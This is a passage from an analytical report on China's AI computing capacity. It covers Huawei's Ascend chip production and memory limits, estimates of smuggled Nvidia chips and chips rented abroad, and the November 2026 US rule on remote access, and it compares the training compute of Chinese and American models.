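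Memory is currently the tighter limit. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already accumulated about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910B needs four stacks and a 910C needs eight. Allowing for packaging failures, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026.

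CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to replace this supply. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, although Huawei ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory.

Packaging is a relative strength for China. Companies such as JCET and Tongfu have packaged chips for decades, and export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding dies. Huawei hopes to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, mainly by fitting more silicon into each package. It also plans to stack logic dies, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips.

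Huawei is most competitive in complete systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, which are together rated at about 295 H100e. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s is rated at about 180, so Huawei's system is more powerful but uses more than five times as many chips. The next version, due in late 2026, connects 8,192 chips. At that size Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed link to every other, so performance depends on software that keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

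Building larger systems does not increase the total supply of chips. McGuire calculates that, even on generous assumptions about chip production, Huawei will have made fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 of the larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia will have made almost 300,000 comparable racks.

### Output in 2026 and the projections

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e), while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be just under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The table breaks down Huawei's output by the source of its memory. The figures in the last column are Epoch AI's chip counts multiplied by the chips' rated speeds, and they add up to slightly less than Epoch AI's own total.

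| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

More than 40% of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and only about 14% on Chinese HBM. The rest comes from the 950PR, which Huawei probably designed around the memory it could get. Its memory is half as fast as the 910C's. This has little effect when a model processes a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, but it slows the model down when it generates the answer.

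News from late 2026 supports the estimate for the 950PR but not the one for the 950DT. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of analysts' research notes, reports that the 950PR is in mass production, with a target of about 750,000 for the year. But it forecasts the 950DT in volume only at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and attributes this to limited production capacity rather than weak demand. If no 950DTs ship in 2026, Huawei's output falls to about 720,000 H100e, or 3.1% of Nvidia's.

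Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing a September Reuters report. Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar have also raised prices. The 950DT is worth about 0.5 H100e, so a buyer pays roughly $74,000 per H100e, only slightly less than the roughly $82,000 that Chinese buyers paid when they bought the H20.

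McGuire made the best-known projection of Huawei's output in December 2025. He projected that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This scenario is deliberately generous and assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His middle scenario assumes half as many chips, which puts Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, falling to 1% by 2027. In both scenarios, Nvidia's production grows by 50% a year from 4.5 million chips, and each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of the company's output in its first year and 80% in its second.

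McGuire's middle scenario now looks too low on volume. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 800,000 Ascends, the same as his generous assumption, and its figure for 2026 is 1.5 million, halfway between his two scenarios. Huawei's stockpile and smuggled memory explain the higher volume. His conclusion still holds because Nvidia's output was growing so quickly.

Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. The projection relies on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It also assumes that Huawei gets all the HBM from a smaller producer, XMC, and 75% of CXMT's in 2026, falling to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chip designers take more. Huawei would then make about 1 million H100e in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

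This estimate understates what Huawei can make without foreign memory because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which do not use HBM. Adding the 950PR to the 950DTs with Chinese HBM gives about 500,000 H100e in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output instead of half a percent. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips without HBM, though it could change them if HBM stays scarce.

More memory alone would not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it, it would reach 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make the equivalent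 of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when Epoch AI measures output by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. With Chinese HBM alone, its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The controls on equipment and memory may therefore leave China further behind in training than in inference.

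### Rated and usable performance

All these totals use the manufacturers' rated speeds. No chip reaches its rated speed in practice, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short than Nvidia's. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although their ratings imply 77%. If 60% is right, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count equal 390,000 H100e instead of 499,000.

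Much of the problem is software. Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Developers often describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

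In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave further training to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), on linked Ascend 910C chips. With the standard open-source set-up, the chips did useful work at 11.67% of their rated speed. Communication between chips took up 52% of the working time the team recorded, and some operations left the arithmetic units mostly idle while the chip moved data. The team raised the figure to 34.22% by rearranging the work across the chips and rewriting the slowest operations. This almost tripled the rate of useful work on the same hardware, but it required specialist work that many labs could not do themselves.

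The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can train a very large model from scratch comes from Meituan, a food delivery company. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports the company's claim that it trained and ran the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model yet to complete full training on Chinese chips. Completing that training is real progress after DeepSeek's trouble with R2. The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, describes training on more than 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over "millions of accelerator-days", without any failure that forced the team to return to an earlier version.

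Meituan has not named the chip. In *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, xyzlabs reports that outsiders have inferred from technical clues, such as memory per die, that it is the Ascend 910C or something similar. If they are right, 50,000 of the chips are together rated at about 38,000 H100e, and many of them probably contain TSMC dies and Korean memory. The run would then show that Chinese engineers can train a large model on Huawei's hardware, but not that Chinese factories can produce that hardware unaided.

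Meituan's figures also allow a rough estimate of efficiency. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

- 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations needed.
- 2 million accelerator-days × 86,400 seconds × 752 trillion operations per second ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations available.

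The first figure is about 8% of the second, or about 16% if Meituan counted each of the 910C's two dies as an accelerator. Actual efficiency was probably higher because the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work of handling long texts, but it would be lower if "millions" meant more than two million. The estimate is broadly in line with the 11.67% that the Shenzhen team got before its improvements. Meituan seems to have made up for using its chips inefficiently by using a great many of them.

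Anyone can now download and test Meituan's LongCat-2.0, but testing cannot confirm which chips it was trained on. In Meituan's own comparison, the model scores 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill, slightly above GPT-5.5 (58.6%) and well below Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%).

### The protected market and its limits

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a home market without Nvidia, which it could not have won by competing. According to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025), the controls accelerated China's efforts to close the gap and deprived American companies of revenue that would have paid for better chips. Tech Policy Press reports that Chinese customers who feared losing access to American technology turned to Huawei, which used the growing demand to expand research and production. More customers should also help Huawei improve its CANN software,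 because they find faults that it can fix.

Huawei has gained customers. Blablová and Rahman note that Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls. By autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu was saying that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

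Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance anyway. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, calls self-reliance a longstanding Communist Party doctrine that predates the chip controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* adds that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and that they want to buy American chips while building up their own industry. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created Beijing's ambition, but it doesn't account as well for the behaviour of Chinese companies, which mostly bought Nvidia's chips while they could, despite the doctrine. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to help Huawei improve.

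There is little research on this question. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the restrictions appear to have spurred Chinese substitutes. In the paper's own data, which cover software rather than chip production, Chinese developers copied open AI projects more often around the time of major US policy decisions, and the increase was much larger than among American developers. This is consistent with a push toward self-reliance.

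The controls on finished chips increased demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many Huawei could make. Rising prices and the delay to the 950DT suggest that the equipment and memory controls now determine Huawei's output. Huawei can still use revenue from the extra demand to help fund factories that open in 2028, but this won't let it make many more chips in 2026.

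Chinese chip production has grown quickly, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei made roughly 530,000 H100e in 2025, about 5% of Nvidia's output if four-fifths of Nvidia's chips that year were Blackwells. In 2026 Huawei's output grows about 1.7-fold and Nvidia's about 2.3-fold, so the production gap widens even as Huawei nearly doubles the number of chips it makes.

Yet the critics can point to growth in the supply of Chinese memory, which the total does not show. According to Epoch AI, Chinese memory supported almost none of Huawei's output in 2025 but should support up to 500,000 H100e in 2026. That is more than twice the computing power China bought in a typical year of H20 sales. Huawei has also brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288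 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960DT should roughly match the H100's rated speed, but it needs 288 gigabytes of fast memory, twice as much as the largest version of the 950DT.

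## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Chinese AI companies also use Nvidia chips that are missing from the figures for legal sales to China. Smugglers bring some into the country, and Chinese companies rent others in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. ChinaTalk's central estimates for these two sources total about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, slightly more than half of the compute available to Chinese companies. The true total could be half or twice as large, and whether China's share of the world's compute fell after 2023 depends largely on it.

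### Two counts of the same smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that compute equal to 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, using evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and evidence of dealers selling them inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two results should roughly agree.

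The diversion count starts with chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025. They total about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the total.

The larger case, at 141,000 H100e, involves the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million of servers to China, but they allege that brokers sent most of the rest there. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity to run them,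 when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The evidence for the other case, which accounts for 111,000 H100e, is much weaker. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Grunewald cites a report that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. Without Megaspeed, the cases would total about 171,000 H100e.

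Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody noticed:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The estimate depends most on the detection rate, for which there is little evidence. Epoch AI assumes a rate of about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching one smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. The diversion count comes to about 530,000 H100e, which at a 25% detection rate implies that about 130,000 of the 282,000 H100e in the known cases reached China. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only about 160,000 at 80%.

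The resale count multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, because some users arrange their own shipments. With middling values, the calculation for 2024 runs as follows:

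- 75 dealers × 1,600 chips ≈ 120,000 chips.
- 120,000 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 146,000 chips.

The full model simulates each dealer separately, and a few very large dealers can greatly raise the total. For the months in 2025 when Washington blocked H20 sales, Epoch AI allows for dealers selling at rates of up to about 40,000 chips a year, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer had handled $400 million of chips. The resale count is about 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

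Epoch AI combined the two counts by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion count. The combined range is narrower than either count's, which is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent. Both counts use some of the same cases, so the published range probably understates the uncertainty.

About three-quarters of the smuggling took place in 2025, when chips equivalent to 480,000 H100s were smuggled into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate. That is several times the compute in the H20s that China bought legally that year. Buyers may have paid 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the controls raised the price of even the chips they failed to stop.

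### Other smuggling estimates

Two earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers only 2024. ChinaTalk's estimate covers the same two years as Epoch AI's.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
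| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 |

The CNAS team modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large volumes directly from server makers and send part of each order to China. The team also found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, where the sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable, and estimates that the number of chips smuggled in 2024 could be from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

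The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and projected 2025 from it, and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. All three also rely on much of the same journalism. Epoch AI's total is higher because it assumes more chips in 2025 and estimates that about half of them were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100e.

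New cases can move these estimates sharply. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, cites a later report in The Information alleging that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive, and some of these chips may also appear in other cases. If the report is right, this one network moved more chips than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined, and Epoch AI was correct to assume that most smuggling had gone undetected.

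Far less smuggling has been documented shipment by shipment. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the trade, because it searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named.

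Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and that outsiders don't know how well other engineers can repair the hardware. Even so, Moonshot AI, a leading lab that makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to financing filings that Grunewald cites. The filings list the servers' owner as a drone distributor that acquired them from a firm owned by an internet alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings.

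### Trade records that do not match

Customs data provide a partly independent check. Juniewicz concludes that the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade in 2024 and 2025 is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 170,000 H100e, or a quarter of Epoch AI's total for all routes.

Legal trade can produce such a mismatch. Suppose a factory in Malaysia assembles ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China, and sells them to a distributor in Singapore, who ships them to China. China will list an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia may list only an export to Singapore.

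Nanos and colleagues report a far larger discrepancy for Taiwan: the servers China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. They accept that different recording methods and trade in ordinary servers can explain part of the gap, so they base their argument for smuggling on the average price of servers reaching China through Malaysia, which rose sharply in 2026 and passed the average for servers bound for the United States. They estimate that the suspicious trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026.

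A high price is good evidence that a server contains AI chips, but weaker evidence that it was smuggled. The US licensed H200 sales to China in 2026, so some of the expensive servers may have contained licensed chips. If all $11 billion worth of servers were smuggled, they would contain about 620,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years would bring the total to nearly 1.3 million.

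SemiAnalysis also has a broader estimate from its own model of where Nvidia's chips go, which draws on private sources. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, excluding the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. The power requirement Grunewald gives for the Supermicro servers implies at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which would reduce the number to 1.2 million.

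Converting those chips into H100e widens the range further. They would equal 1.2 to 1.5 million H100e if they were all H100s or H200s, and 2.1 to 2.6 million if they had the same mix of Hoppers and Blackwells as in the Supermicro case. The lower figures fit well with Epoch AI's estimate plus the suspicious trade of 2026. The higher ones would mean either that Epoch AI's central estimate is much too low or that smuggling grew enormously this year.

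### Renting chips outside China

Renting a restricted chip abroad was generally legal until November 2026, as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China. Guidance issued in May by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require legitimate data-centre operators to cut off existing customers. Renting was sometimes close to owning. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money, took its Malaysian business as collateral and rented its chips.

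ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up individual projects, the largest of which is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk used confirmed chip counts where it could find them. For data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, it estimated ranges from tender documents and other reports. It then scaled up the total to account for rentals it had not found. It asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say.

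Other estimates are lower. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies, compared with the 36% implied by ChinaTalk's figures. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.81 million H100e inside China is right, Wang's share implies about 780,000 H100e of rentals. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Given Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, that leaves less than about 700,000 H100e for rentals.

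Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress projected that Chinese companies would have access to about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk estimated that they had already reached that level in the spring, so the two sources disagree about timing even though their figures are similar. All these estimates fall within ChinaTalk's very wide range, in which rentals supply between a quarter and half of Chinese compute.

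The Institute for Progress expected the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e during 2027. That increase would have been about twice Huawei's entire output in 2026, so rentals were on course to become the main source of new compute for Chinese companies. The 2.8-fold rise would still have been slower than the growth of the world total, which has averaged about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

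Delays in sending data to and from China probably do not prevent Chinese companies from using most of this compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects that they do. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and engineers can start and monitor a run from anywhere. Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are probably a greater obstacle.

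A better reason to value rented chips less than owned ones is that their owners can take them away. Patel and colleagues used this to argue for allowing rentals, since the US government could cut off Chinese labs' access almost at once. They added that American companies earned the profits and that the government could monitor what the labs were doing. They also expected labs that could rent Nvidia's chips to have slightly less reason to adopt Chinese ones.

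### The November 2026 rule and its first effects

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced two licence requirements on 19 November. One covers chips for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies. The other covers all advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is likely. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting requirements, but they still need a licence to ship chips for large rentals to Chinese customers.

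Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total performance score above 12 million. The score is the same one that BIS uses for individual chips, added up across the chips that serve Chinese customers:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

About 300 B200s, a tiny fraction of the rentals ChinaTalk counts, would also reach the limit. Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 separate data centres to rent a million H100e without crossing it. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network.

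The rule also applies when an operator that already has its chips begins renting them to Chinese customers. Operators that were doing so before the rule must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to finish, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule could be a near-ban or a modest obstacle. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. Compliance with this exemption will be hard to check because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. Rentals inside the United States are another gap. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, and the new requirement concerns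 exports and transfers in other countries.

The Commerce Department may not enforce the rule enthusiastically. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish.

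Suppliers and lenders reacted within days all the same:

- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, Kok and colleagues report. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the loan would have bought about 27,000 H100e.
- Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders.
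- Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.
- SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary.

These reports mostly concern future capacity. A cancelled delivery prevents a data centre from growing, but Chinese customers can keep using installed chips at least until the February deadline. Tencent and Alibaba have warned investors of disruption. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent scarce domestic chips from larger rivals. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train models at home and run them for users abroad.

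### Adding up all the sources

ChinaTalk's four sources add up to about 2.84 million H100e, or 14% of the world total of 20 million.

| Source | Central estimate (million H100e) | 90% range | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19 to 1.35 | 16% |
| Chinese designers | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 | 32% |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 | 36% |
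| Total | 2.84 | 1.8 to 4.8 | 100% |

The estimated total is 9% to 24% of the world's compute. Using Epoch AI's smuggling figure instead of ChinaTalk's raises the central estimate slightly, to 15%.

ChinaTalk also commissioned a separate estimate of how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and it again came to about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after finishing. ChinaTalk still says it is confident only in the order of magnitude, which is sensible given the ranges in the table.

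A reader of the estimate pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The official's figure equals about 1.6 million H100e if he meant 16-bit operations, which is close to ChinaTalk's 1.81 million for chips inside China. It equals only about 800,000 if he meant 8-bit operations, because an H100 runs those twice as fast.

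The 5%, 10% and 14% figures for China's share are compatible because they include different chips:

| What the count includes | Million H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips, by ownership | 1.12 | 5.6% |
| Adding other Chinese designers and older American chips | 1.36 | 6.8% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.81 | 9.1% |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.84 | 14.2% |

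The third row is close to the 10% that Epoch AI finds when it counts chips by location. The last row counts chips by who uses them. If American companies use all the compute in the United States, which is 72% of the world's total, or about 14.4 million H100e, the ratio of US to Chinese compute is about 5, compared with 7 by location and 13 by ownership.

### How much hidden compute would cancel the fall

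China's legal purchases fell from about 15% of the world's compute in October 2023 to about 2% at the end of 2025. Domestic chips made up part of the difference, and smuggled and rented chips could have made up the rest:

hidden compute needed = China's earlier share × world total now − legal and domestic compute now

Suppose that in October 2023 Chinese companies used nothing except chips they had bought legally. To keep a 15% share at the end of 2025, they would have needed:

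0.15 × 20 million − 1.36 million = 1.64 million H100e

ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled and rented compute add up to 1.48 million. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead raises the total to 1.69 million. On this assumption, smuggled and rented compute would have almost exactly offset the fall in China's share.

But Chinese companies were already using some other compute in October 2023, when the world total was only about 1.5 million H100e, so even a small amount would have substantially changed China's share.

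| Rented, smuggled and domestic compute in October 2023 (H100e) | China's share then | Hidden compute needed at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1.64 million |
| 30,000 | 17% | 2.04 million |
| 75,000 | 20% | 2.64 million |
| 150,000 | 25% | 3.64 million |

Nobody has published a good estimate for the first column. Smuggling was probably minor, since a CNAS study in late 2023 found relatively low volumes. But Chinese companies had begun to rent more chips abroad after the 2022 controls, and several Chinese designers were already selling their own. The total was probably a few tens of thousands of H100e. China's share by use would then have fallen from 17–20% to about 14% or 15%, a much smaller drop than the legal sales figures suggest. It may not have fallen at all, because hidden compute of 2 million H100e or more is well within the published ranges.

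The compute gap between the two countries has grown in absolute terms, even after counting hidden compute. If Chinese companies had 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range, the United States would still be ahead by more than 9 million, about six times the world's total AI compute in October 2023.

The November rule could reverse much of the increase in China's share that came from renting compute abroad. If every overseas data centre had stopped serving Chinese companies at the end of 2025 and nothing had replaced the lost compute, China's share by use would have fallen from 14% to 9%, and the ratio of US to Chinese compute would have risen from about 5 to about 8.

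## Training compute of particular labs, models and data centres

Even an accurate national total does not show how much compute any one AI lab can use. The five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's operational AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Leading American labs appear to have pulled further ahead of Chinese ones in the chips they use and their spending on computing. It is much less clear whether the gap in compute between their individual training runs has grown. A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that outsiders had been overestimating at least some of the American labs' compute.

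### Estimating the compute behind one model

Labs rarely publish the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, uses a developer's own figure where there is one. Otherwise researchers can apply the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, as with LongCat-2.0, or work from the hardware:

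operations ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × rated operations per second × share of that speed achieved

DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3, its December 2024 model, for both calculations. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. An H800 is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that a lab achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's rated speed.

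- From the model: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- From the hardware, at 15%: 2.788 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.15 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.
- From the hardware, at 35%: about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The results agree if DeepSeek's chips ran at about 33% of their rated 16-bit speed. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours could have misjudged the training compute by a factor of two.

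The same chip-hours produced the most famous price in recent AI history:

2.788 million hours × $2 per hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 cost $2 an hour. It said the total covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips.

DeepSeek's run used 2,048 H800s and lasted about 57 days. Chinese companies had legally bought roughly 100 times that much compute by October 2023, so controls on later sales could hardly have stopped a run this small.

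### Chinese and American models compared

The table gives estimates for several models from late 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Developer | Training operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | OpenAI | 4 × 10²⁵ | Speculative estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | DeepSeek | 4 × 10²⁴ | Estimate |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | Meituan | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Published parameters and data |
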